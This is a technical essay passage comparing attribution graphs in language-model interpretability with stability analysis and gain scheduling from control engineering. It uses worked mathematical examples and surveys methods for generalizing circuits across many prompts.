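where $\lambda$ drifts upward at a steady rate $r$ and $\mu$ is a positive constant. If $\lambda$ stops at any value, the system has a stable equilibrium at $-\lambda - \sqrt{\mu}$ with a slope of $-2\sqrt{\mu}$. Tracking the Jacobian across all values of $\lambda$ therefore gives the same reassuring number each time. But the equilibrium itself moves as $\lambda$ drifts, and the state has to keep up with it. In terms of $y = x + \lambda$, the equation becomes $dy/dt = y^2 - \mu + r$, which has no equilibrium once $r$ exceeds $\mu$. For $\mu = 1$, a system that can follow a drift of 0.9 indefinitely will lose its stable state and run away at a drift of 1.1. The Jacobian in the moving coordinate $y$ does reveal this, since its slope at the stable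 state, $-2\sqrt{\mu - r}$, reaches zero at $r = \mu$. To find it, one has to vary the speed of the drift as well as the value of $\lambda$.

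## How far the comparison with stability analysis holds

The comparison between attribution graphs and stability analysis can be set out as a short argument:

1. Both methods replace a nonlinear system with a linear one, using values from a single operating point.
2. A linear description made at one point gives no information about behavior far from that point.
3. Claims about the system's general behavior therefore need other evidence in both cases.

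The conclusion is right, but the premises leave out several differences. Control engineers have for decades used matrices that are closer to the frozen map than a Jacobian is, and their mistakes in using these matrices are instructive.

### The operating point is not an equilibrium

Every layer adds something to the residual stream, so the activations on a prompt are not at an equilibrium. The stream would stay constant only if every layer added nothing, and such a model could predict the next token only from the current one.

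A closer counterpart is linearization along a trajectory. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, explain that engineers can expand a nonlinear system around a moving path as well as around a resting point. Small deviations from the path then follow a linear equation whose matrix changes along the way. If layers play the part of time steps and $J_\ell$ is the true Jacobian of layer $\ell$ on the prompt, a small change $\delta x_0$ in the embeddings becomes

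$$\delta x_L \approx J_L \cdots J_2\, J_1\, \delta x_0$$

after $L$ layers. The eigenvalue test assumes that the same matrix acts at every step, so it doesn't apply to this product. It also concerns what happens eventually, and an 18-layer model stops after 18 steps.

Away from an equilibrium, the expansion generally also has a constant term. Leith and Leithead warn engineers against dropping such constants from their local models, because a controller designed without them can make the real system unstable. Attribution graphs keep their constants as biases and error nodes, but a reader who looks only at the features ignores some of them.

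### What each method guarantees nearby

The second premise is true of both methods, but it wrongly suggests that an attribution graph is unreliable only for large changes. The Jacobian is reliable for small changes around an equilibrium, but in the example with two keys, the frozen map left out two thirds of the effect of even a tiny change.

A graph can also correctly predict the effect of a large change. Unlike a tangent, the local replacement model can represent a feature switching off, and its predictions can hold far from the original prompt if attention and normalization barely change. Researchers have to find out by experiment when the predictions hold.

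The two methods also serve different purposes. A stability test determines only whether the system returns to equilibrium. Leith and Leithead separate results of this kind from results about approximation. A stable linear system can guarantee that the nonlinear one stays within bounds even though their solutions differ considerably. An attribution graph divides a number into contributions, so the sizes of those contributions must be accurate, and a guarantee that the effects stay bounded would be of little use to its reader.

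### Why a loop-free graph has only zero eigenvalues

Applying the eigenvalue test to an attribution graph would give only zero eigenvalues. Suppose the matrix lists the nodes from the output back to the inputs, and the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the strength of the connection from node $j$ to node $i$. Influence runs only forward, so every nonzero entry lies above the diagonal, and any such matrix has only zero eigenvalues.

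The smallest interesting case has two nodes:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of activity in the second node adds 10 units to the first. A disturbance of 1 in the second node therefore becomes 10 after one step, then disappears after two because $N^2$ is the zero matrix. Both eigenvalues of $N$ are 0, so by the test for repeated maps, no system could be more stable. If the weight were 0.1 instead of 10, the disturbance would shrink in the first step, but the eigenvalues would be the same. The test thus gives the same result for every attribution graph, whether it amplifies or damps signals.

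Eigenvalues would matter if the graph had loops. Ameisen and colleagues measure total influence with the sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$. Their graphs have no loops, so the sum has finitely many nonzero terms and stays finite however large the weights are. In a network with loops, it converges only if every eigenvalue of $A$ has an absolute value below 1. If two nodes each raise the other by 0.5 per unit, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and a signal of 1 comes back to its source as 0.25, then 0.0625 and so on, for a total of one third. If the weights are 1.2, each round trip multiplies the signal by 1.44 and the sum grows without limit.

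Singular values are a better measure of amplification in a single pass. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For $N$, that factor is 10. Golden uses singular values to analyze the detached Jacobians of whole language models. Those matrices are square, so they also have eigenvalues, but an eigenvalue describes what happens when a matrix acts again on its own output, and a standard language model doesn't feed its output embedding back in place of one of its input embeddings.

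Zero eigenvalues can even hide unlimited growth if the matrix changes from step to step. Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Like $N$, $M$ reduces any disturbance to zero in two steps when it acts alone. But if the two alternate, $N$ turns (0, 1) into (10, 0) and $M$ turns that into (0, 100), so the disturbance grows a hundredfold every two steps. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so checking each layer's eigenvalues separately could not rule out such growth.

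### State-dependent matrices

Golden's detached Jacobian expresses a model's output as an input-dependent matrix times the input, $f(x) = A(x)\,x$. Control engineers write a system's rate of change in the same way and call this the state-dependent coefficient form. Çimen's *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control* surveys a popular method based on it. At each instant, the controller evaluates the matrices at the current state, treats them as constant, solves the resulting linear control problem and applies the solution. Engineers have used the method for missiles, satellites, oil tankers and an artificial pancreas. Çimen observes that successful applications have outpaced the theory.

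The controller computes a new matrix as soon as the state has moved, whereas a researcher with an attribution graph uses the old one to predict what an intervention will do.

Two facts from Çimen's survey also matter for frozen maps. First, if $f(0) = 0$, every smooth factorization equals the true Jacobian at $x = 0$. This is useful for controllers because they steer the state toward zero, but a language model never runs on an all-zero input. Second, a system with more than one component has infinitely many factorizations. If $A_1(x)$ and $A_2(x)$ both reproduce $f(x)$, so does any mixture $\alpha A_1(x) + (1-\alpha)A_2(x)$.

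The choice among them can reverse a conclusion about stability. In 1992, Banks and Mhana claimed that if all eigenvalues of $A(x)$ have negative real parts at every state, the system returns to zero from any start. Tsiotras, Corless and Rotea (1996), in *Counterexample to a recent result on the stability of nonlinear systems*, refuted this in two pages with the system

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + x_1^2 x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2, \qquad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & x_1^2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

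Both eigenvalues of $A(x)$ are −1 everywhere. Yet from the starting point (2, 2), the first component follows

$$x_1(t) = \frac{2}{2e^{-t} - e^{t}},$$

and the denominator reaches zero at $t = \ln\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. The state becomes infinite in a third of a time unit, although every frozen matrix along the way belongs to a stable linear system.

One can also factor this system by treating $x_1x_2$ as a coefficient of $x_1$, which makes the top left entry $-1 + x_1x_2$ and the top right entry zero. The table compares the possible matrices at (2, 2), where the true rate of change is (6, −2).

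| Matrix at (2, 2) | Eigenvalues | Matrix times the state |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization of Tsiotras and colleagues | −1 and −1 | (6, −2) |
| Alternative factorization | 3 and −1 | (6, −2) |
| Equal mixture of the two | 1 and −1 | (6, −2) |
| True Jacobian | 7 and −1 | (22, −2) |

All three factorizations are exact at this point, but one looks stable and the other two look unstable. Attribution methods leave the same freedom in choosing which factor of a product to freeze, so an exact match with the output is not evidence that the frozen matrix has the right eigenvalues.

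Later researchers looked for extra conditions that would make the inference valid. Symmetry is one: if $A(x)$ is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are negative, the length of the state shrinks at every moment. The matrix of an attribution graph can't meet this condition, because influence in the graph runs in only one direction. Çimen's survey also lists growth conditions that Langson and Alleyne proposed in 2002 for a class of systems. A year after the survey, *A counter example to a recent result on the stability of non-linear systems* (Muhammad and van der Woude, 2009) showed that those growth conditions are not sufficient.

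### Gain scheduling

Gain scheduling is a related technique for controlling machines whose behavior varies with operating conditions, such as an aircraft that responds differently to its controls at different air pressures. Engineers design a linear controller for each of several operating points and interpolate between the controllers as conditions change. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, note that the technique works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but that good behavior at every fixed setting does not guarantee good behavior while the setting is changing.

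They demonstrate this with a system of two variables whose matrix changes with time while its eigenvalues stay at

$$\lambda = \frac{a - 2 \pm \sqrt{a^2 - 4}}{2}.$$

For $a = 1.5$ the eigenvalues have real part −0.25, so the system would settle down if the matrix stopped changing at any moment. But because the matrix keeps changing, one solution grows as $e^{(a-1)t} = e^{0.5t}$. Shamma and Athans explain that each frozen system enlarges some disturbances before it shrinks them. If the matrix changes with the right timing, the state keeps growing, as it does when $N$ and $M$ alternate. Unstable frozen systems can also combine into a stable one.

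They also prove a condition under which frozen analysis is safe. Suppose that in every frozen system a disturbance never exceeds $m$ times its original size and dies away at least as fast as $m e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is now a positive decay rate. The moving system remains bounded if its matrix changes no faster than

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{4\,m \ln m}$$

per unit of time, and it decays if the change is slower still. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 0.18 for $m = 2$ and 0.011 for $m = 10$. If $m = 1$, there is no temporary growth and no speed limit. The condition is cautious, so a system that violates it may still be stable.

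*Gain Scheduling* (1992) describes the usual rule of thumb as "schedule on a slow variable" and traces it to basic principles of control. A language model has no obvious slow variable. The quantities that researchers freeze, attention patterns and normalization denominators, are part of the computation, and the patterns can respond to a changed feature in the next layer. Researchers can instead check the size of the response, rather than its speed, by recording the attention patterns with and without the intervention. If the patterns barely differ, freezing them introduced little error.

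### Weights that sum to one

Some engineers blend their local models with weights that depend on the state:

$$F(x) = \sum_i \mu_i(x)\,F_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \mu_i(x) = 1.$$

An attention head has the same structure, with attention weights in place of the $\mu_i$ and copied values in place of the $F_i$. In both cases, freezing the weights omits the part of the slope that comes from changes in the weights. Leith and Leithead note that this part can dominate where the weights change quickly, and the behavior of the blend is then only weakly related to that of the local models. They conclude that designing a controller one local model at a time is suitable only where there is little blending or the system changes slowly enough. Freezing attention is similarly risky on a prompt where a head splits its attention between two positions and a small change in the scores would shift it toward one of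 them.

A different mistake is to use a derivative where a factorization is needed. Leith and Leithead's *Counter-Example to a Common LPV Gain-Scheduling Design Approach* constructs a system with the term $-|x|x$, whose slope is $-2|x|$. A common design method collects such slopes from the equilibria and multiplies them by the full state, which gives $-2|x|x$, twice the real term. The resulting controller met its target on this model, settling in under two seconds after a requested move from −3.16 to 0, but appeared to be unstable on the real system. It did meet the target on the real system for a larger move, from −3.16 to 6, so a few successful tests would not have exposed the error. Multiplying true derivatives by full activations in a language model causes the same kind of double counting.

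Their remedy is to describe how the velocity changes instead of the state. Differentiating the rule $dx/dt = f(x)$ with respect to time gives, for $w = dx/dt$,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = J(x)\,w .$$

This equation is exact at every state, at equilibrium or not, and has no constant term. For the cubic system of the previous section, it is $dw/dt = (1 - 3x^2)\,w$. Freezing $J$ at one state again gives only a local description, but engineers can combine descriptions from many states to approximate the whole motion as closely as they like. Linear descriptions can therefore support global conclusions if there are enough of them and they use the true Jacobian.

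### Depth as time

A transformer has two processes that could count as time. One is depth, the progress of the residual stream through the layers. Its update, $x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{(layer output)}$, resembles the small steps a computer takes to solve a differential equation. But each layer applies a different rule, and the number of steps is fixed in advance.

Something like feedback can still occur across layers. A feature at layer 5 can't influence layer 4, but it can strengthen a feature at layer 6 that represents the same concept. In a per-layer transcoder graph, for example, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other.

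A toy version shows what is at stake. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths of the Copenhagen and Denmark signals, and let each layer add a fifth of each signal to the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} c \\ d \end{pmatrix}_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} c \\ d \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8, so the sum of the two signals grows by 20 percent per layer. Starting from $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, the signals reach $c = 1.41$ and $d = 1.08$ after five layers. The eigenvalue 1.2 is informative because the same matrix acts at every layer. In an attribution graph, the Copenhagen and Denmark signals would each have a separate node at every layer, and the graph's matrix would have only zero eigenvalues. The reinforcement would appear as edges between the two concepts across successive layers.

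With a cross-layer transcoder, one early Copenhagen feature can write the right amount to every later layer directly, so the graph reproduces the growth to 1.41 without a chain of intermediate features or any contribution from the Denmark signal. This shortens the paths and keeps a single missing feature from stopping a researcher who is tracing them back. But if an experimenter holds the Denmark signal at zero, $c$ stays at 1 in the toy system, whereas such a graph would still predict 1.41.

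Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model contains this interaction. One could test it by suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers and checking whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers. The experimenter would have to let the MLPs in between respond, which rules out constrained patching across those layers.

### Generation as time

The other process is generation, in which the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is a true feedback loop whose state is the text so far, and it can continue for thousands of steps. An attribution graph covers one of these steps.

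The linear description has to be recomputed at each generation step. Golden illustrates this with Llama 3.2 3B. Given only the beginning-of-text token, the model generated the three tokens of "The 201", the start of "The 2019-2020 season". The matrix for the beginning-of-text token was different at each of the three steps, although the token itself stayed the same.

Stability analysis does not transfer easily to this loop either, because text changes in whole tokens. A sentence cannot be changed by an infinitely small amount, so the step from one text to the next has no Jacobian. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest logit, and the top two candidates have logits of 5.00 and 4.99. Raising the second logit by 0.005 leaves the text the same, but raising it by 0.02 changes the chosen token, and everything written afterward may differ. The edges into the two logits can help explain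 why the margin was so narrow, but not what text would follow each choice.

Long-run states exist in this loop as well. If a model always picks the most likely token and sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, its output must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. In practice, models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase long before they run out of possible texts. Such repetition resembles a stable cycle, and the prompts that lead to it resemble a basin of attraction. Mapping those prompts requires running the model from many starting points.

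### What could count as a bifurcation

When an attention head switches from one position to another, its output can change abruptly, but in a single pass this is a steep crossover and not a bifurcation. With two positions and a score gap of $kx$, the attention weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-kx})$. It rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x$ increases by $4.4/k$, which is 0.44 for $k = 10$ and 0.044 for $k = 100$. However steep the curve, each $x$ has exactly one output, and lowering $x$ again retraces the same curve. The cubic system, by contrast, had two stable states, and its history determined which one it occupied.

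The jump at a JumpReLU feature's threshold is not a bifurcation either, because a single pass has no long-run states whose number could change.

Attention can produce a genuine bifurcation if its output is fed back as its next input. Suppose that a head has two stored patterns, +1 and −1, and that each serves as both key and value. The current state $x$ is the query, and a constant $\beta$ scales the attention scores. The next state is

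$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{e^{\beta x}\cdot 1 + e^{-\beta x}\cdot(-1)}{e^{\beta x} + e^{-\beta x}} = \tanh(\beta x).$$

This is a one-dimensional case of the update rule for modern Hopfield networks, which use attention to recover a stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy version. Zero is always a fixed point, and the update's slope there is $\beta$. When $\beta$ passes 1, zero becomes unstable and a stable fixed point appears on each side of it, a change called a pitchfork bifurcation.

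| $\beta$ | Fixed points | True slope at 0 | True slope at the outer states | Frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none exist | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none exist | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 and ±0.503 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 and ±0.9575 | 2 | 0.166 | 0 |

The frozen slope is always zero because the query affects only the attention weights, and freezing holds those constant. At $x = 0$ the frozen head gives each pattern a weight of 0.5 and outputs 0 for any query. Zero is therefore perfectly stable under the frozen map for every $\beta$. The true Jacobian at zero passes 1 exactly where the bifurcation occurs, so an analyst could find the bifurcation by tracking the Jacobian but not by tracking the frozen map.

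At the outer states, both methods fail to show that another stable state exists. When $\beta = 2$ and the system rests at 0.9575, the frozen map predicts that any query leads straight back to 0.9575. The tangent, with its slope of 0.166, predicts that any disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. If the state is moved to −0.5, the frozen map predicts 0.9575 after one step and the tangent predicts 0.715, but the state goes to −0.76, then −0.91, and settles at −0.9575. Simulation from different starts finds both states, with 0.1 leading to 0.954 and −0.1 to −0.954 after six steps.

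Recomputing the attention pattern at every step makes each frozen map exact for that step, as in the state-dependent controllers. From a state of 0.1, the weights are 0.599 and 0.401, and the output is 0.197, the correct next state. If the weights then stay frozen, the state stays at 0.197 instead of climbing toward 0.9575.

This example is an illustration and doesn't model what happens inside Claude or Llama. Standard transformers don't feed a head's output back into the same head, and their layers contain residual connections, normalization and MLPs. The example is more relevant to looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same block of layers repeatedly. If such a model settles after enough passes, it reaches an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, and the eigenvalues of the block's true Jacobian there indicate whether small disturbances die out. An attribution graph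 of the same run, with a separate set of nodes for every pass, would still have only zero eigenvalues.

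## From one prompt to many

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", meaning records of a single run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y for any two numbers. To find the general rule, researchers have to combine evidence from many prompts, and they have managed this only for a few narrow tasks.

### The addition case

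In the earlier graph for 36 + 59, the last-digit path runs through a lookup-table feature. It fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. Other pairs of digits need other lookup features, so a graph for a different problem can have the same layout but share few nodes.

The architecture makes a step of this kind necessary. With attention and normalization frozen, a feature's preactivation is a contribution from the first number, plus one from the second, plus a constant. If $h(x, y)$ is the preactivation on the problem x + y, it follows that

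$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

Suppose a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and lookup features provide the intermediate step.

Methods that look at many problems together lead to a different explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. For the last digit, this can be pictured as a dial with ten marks 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the mark for 5. Adding angles works for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair.

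Lindsey and colleagues observed that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, and noted that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry. The two accounts may still describe the same computation, since some addition features resemble pieces of periodic waves. Others, such as features for sums that begin with particular digits, don't fit the helix. Nobody has yet shown how to recover the dial from the lookup features.

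### Weights that hold for every prompt

When only the residual connection joins two features, the virtual weight between them doesn't depend on the prompt. Researchers can therefore use it as a global weight, written $V_{st}$ for a source $s$ and a later target $t$, and study connections without choosing a prompt.

Interference makes global weights hard to read. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a transcoder has features, so the feature vectors overlap, and two features that never fire on the same text can have a large weight between them. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. Among five million upstream features with random directions, more than 3,000 would have a weight above 0.05 by chance, and a genuine connection of that strength would be hard to distinguish from them. When Anthropic's researchers listed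 the largest global weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central issue for anyone moving from single examples to general circuits, and say that avoiding it was their main motive for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, almost all features are inactive, so most accidental connections have no effect.

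One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and the averages run over a large body of text. An accidental weight of 0.08 becomes zero if the features never fire together. A genuine weight of 0.05 becomes 0.1 if the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target fires. With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But the ranking now depends heavily on which features occur together, and some connections with tiny weights came out near the top. The correction also hides sources that reliably silence their targets. A simple cutoff on size would do no better. Later work at Anthropic measured how removing individual weights changed a model's training loss, and found helpful and harmful weights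 at every size.

Global weights also omit attention, because they cover only what a feature contributes at its own position. In the acronym example, the features for "Digital" affect the end of the prompt through attention heads, so no global weight corresponds to those edges. Researchers could compute a separate weight through each head, but they would still need to know when the head attends from one position to the other. These weights would also leave out paths through several heads in a row.

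The clearest success again comes from addition. Anthropic's researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems with numbers below 100, which left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most of the connections among these features were interpretable. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. These connections partly explain how the model computes x + y in general, rather than one particular sum, but finding them depended on a task whose inputs researchers could list in full.

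### Tracing attention on thousands of prompts

Another approach is to trace a separate circuit for each of many prompts and then compare the circuits. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, an improved form of "attention-causal communication". The method needs no transcoder, and it explains why each head attends where it does, whereas attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

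ACC++ starts by splitting a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side:

$$W_Q^T W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}.$$

This is a singular value decomposition, and in GPT-2 small it gives 64 pairs per head. The method then projects the output of every earlier head, MLP and embedding onto each direction. Each projection is a candidate signal. Candidate $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the attention score of position $j$, and the score is the sum of these contributions over all candidates.

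QK attributions stop at the scores, but ACC++ goes on to the attention weights. It multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0, where every position has an equal weight, to 1, where the weights are the real ones. If $p_j(t)$ is the weight on position $j$ along the way, candidate $i$ receives this credit for the final weight on position $s$:

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big[c_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big]\,dt .$$

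The bracket compares what the candidate adds to position $s$ with what it adds to the average position. A candidate that raises every score equally therefore receives no attribution, which removes one weakness of QK attributions. The general technique is called integrated gradients, and it also handles saturation. In the earlier example of a saturated head, feature $b$ added 20 to the score of key 1, while key 2 had a score of 10.

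| Candidate | Added to keys 1 and 2 | Derivative times contribution | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $b$ | 20 and 0 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| Constant at key 2 | 0 and 10 | −0.0005 | −0.50 |
| A signal that raises both | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients assign credit to $b$ because they also include the part of the path where the softmax is steep. The credits sum to 0.50, the rise from an equal weight of 0.5 to a final weight of almost 1.

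ACC++ next removes candidates in order of credit until the weight on position $s$ falls below a threshold. In the main experiment, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of positions the head could attend to, which is 0.125 for 20 positions. The removed candidates are the explanation for that head. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the search for each attention head it reaches, working backward through the layers.

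Most of the resulting signals use a single direction. Removing them changed the models' performance substantially, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. But every edge in these circuits leads into an attention head, so the circuits don't show how an MLP computed what it wrote. A transcoder graph has the opposite limitation, since it shows the MLP computation but not how the attention patterns were computed.

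### Families of prompts

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to indirect object identification, the task in the earlier "Mary and John" example. Most researchers had looked for one circuit for the whole task. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), few researchers had tested a circuit on prompts outside the format used to find it, and those tests were limited. Ge and colleagues had noticed subtle differences in GPT-2 between prompts that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary", although the answer to both is "Mary".

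The new dataset had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For every prompt that a model answered correctly, the researchers recorded the circuit as a set of edges, each labeled with the direction it used. They measured the difference between two circuits by the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the edges found in either circuit that the two don't share. For example, two circuits that have three edges each and share two of them have four distinct edges, two of them unshared, so their distance is 0.5. An algorithm then grouped similar circuits.

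| Model | What separates the groups |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order, clearly |
| Pythia-160M | Wording, with little effect of name order |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither clearly, with some tendency to split by name order |

The researchers conclude that no model has a single circuit for the task and that the circuits fall into a few families. The evidence for families is strong in GPT-2 and weak in Gemma, where circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits in general.

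The count also depends on how finely one describes a circuit. Groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads and MLPs took part. In Pythia, prompts about people "working at" a place and prompts about people "commuting to" it formed separate groups, but most of the heads in one group had a close match in the other.

The difference is more substantial in GPT-2. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and a late head then attends to "Kelly" and copies the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so that signal would pick the wrong person. The same late head instead responds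 to more general signals about parallel structure. Its inputs in the two cases point in partly opposite directions. Averaging over both name orders would show that the head is in the circuit, but not that it finds the name in two ways.

The labels deserve some caution. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its label passed a statistical test, which required only that the label fit the signal's strongest examples reliably more often than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma.

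The revised paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extends the comparison to several languages. Models reused the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. In a case study of four languages, related languages had more similar circuits.

### Following one graph's features across prompts

Building one graph and then observing its features on other prompts takes less work than building a graph for every prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The Goodfire team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for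 1711 and selected its most influential features. They then ran those features on about 100 starting years and calculated which final years each one promoted.

Many features were far more specialized than one would guess from the graph alone. One affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was 1711. A third promoted two-digit years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Some features seemed irrelevant or even harmful. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and another, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, promoted small numbers.

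Goodfire notes that selecting features on a single prompt may have let in distractors, and that combining scores from several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Because the features are narrow, a graph for 1750 would probably contain different ones. A reader of either graph might see a "greater than" feature without realizing that it applies to only a few years.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they behave on other prompts. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, and a program records where each feature fires most strongly. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaks on "is". On the other prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the program labels it as a feature for saying "capital". Fixed rules assign each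 feature a role and merge features with the same role and name.

In the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, this placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The grouped graph had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a human-made version that used only 21 features.

The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the features for one item and amplifying those for another, to see whether the answer changed accordingly. They did not freeze attention, so it could change in response. As a control, they changed the same number of random features in the same layers.

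| Subject | Swaps tested | Success with groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each swap, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted the best result, which inflates the success rates. They did the same with the random features, so the gap between the columns is more reliable than either figure. The swaps show that groups found in one graph can be combined with groups from another. All four subjects involve recalling a fact in two steps, and the researchers haven't tested other kinds of reasoning.

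None of these projects merges many graphs into one general circuit. Lindsey and colleagues list that as future work, along with new replacement models that preserve the geometry of representations.

### Joining local pieces in recurrent networks

Researchers who study recurrent neural networks have gone further in joining local descriptions. A recurrent network applies the same update to its state at every step, so it is a dynamical system of the kind that stability analysis was designed for. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, searched trained networks for states where the dynamics stop or almost stop. If the state follows $dx/dt = F(x)$, they minimized

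$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

from many starting points. A minimum of zero is a fixed point. A small positive minimum is a slow point, where the state lingers without resting. The cubic system from the section on stability has one near −0.577 when $h = 0.4$, just after its left-hand equilibrium has disappeared.

They computed the true Jacobian at each point, then combined the results. One network had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input channels, so it had eight possible memories, each with its own stable fixed point. Saddle points lay between them, attracting the state along most directions and repelling it along a few. The stable points explained how the network stored a memory, and the saddles explained how a new pulse moved the network to another.

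Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The fixed points lay close to a line, and a network's position along the line recorded the balance of positive and negative words so far. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a second model alongside the recurrent network to choose the points for linearization and switch between them automatically.

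Research on language models has adopted the practice of collecting many local descriptions and sorting them into types, but not the method for joining them. All the Jacobians of a recurrent network describe the same state space, and simulated trajectories show how the network moves from one region to another. Attribution graphs for different prompts have different nodes, and the model doesn't move from one prompt to the next. The circuit families in GPT-2 therefore show which prompts resemble each other, but not where one family ends and another begins.

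### A stepwise test of where a graph stops holding

Researchers could find such boundaries by changing a prompt gradually and checking the graph at each step, much as engineers track a Jacobian while a parameter changes. The procedure below is a proposal, although researchers have tried several of its parts.

1. Choose a starting prompt and something to vary in order, such as the strength of a feature or the year in a sentence.
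2. Build the graph at the starting point and use its frozen model to predict the output after one step.
3. Run the original model at the new setting, with attention and normalization free to respond, and compare the outputs.
4. Build a new graph there. Record how far the attention weights moved and which features switched on or off.
5. Repeat from the new graph. Where a prediction fails, use smaller steps to locate the failure.

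The comparison must use the old graph's prediction, because a new graph reproduces the output by construction. When the experimenter varies a feature's strength, the new graph has to include that intervention. When the prompt varies, the number of tokens should stay the same so that positions line up.

The attention head with two keys shows what the test would measure. Its feature $a$ affects both the attention score and the copied value.

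| $a$ | Weight on key 1 | True output | Predicted by first graph | Predicted by previous graph | Share of last change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 1.75 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 52% |

The first graph's error grows steadily. Rebuilding the graph keeps the error from accumulating, but each new graph still fails to predict much of the next change. The predictions improve as the head's attention concentrates on key 1, because the attention can then change less.

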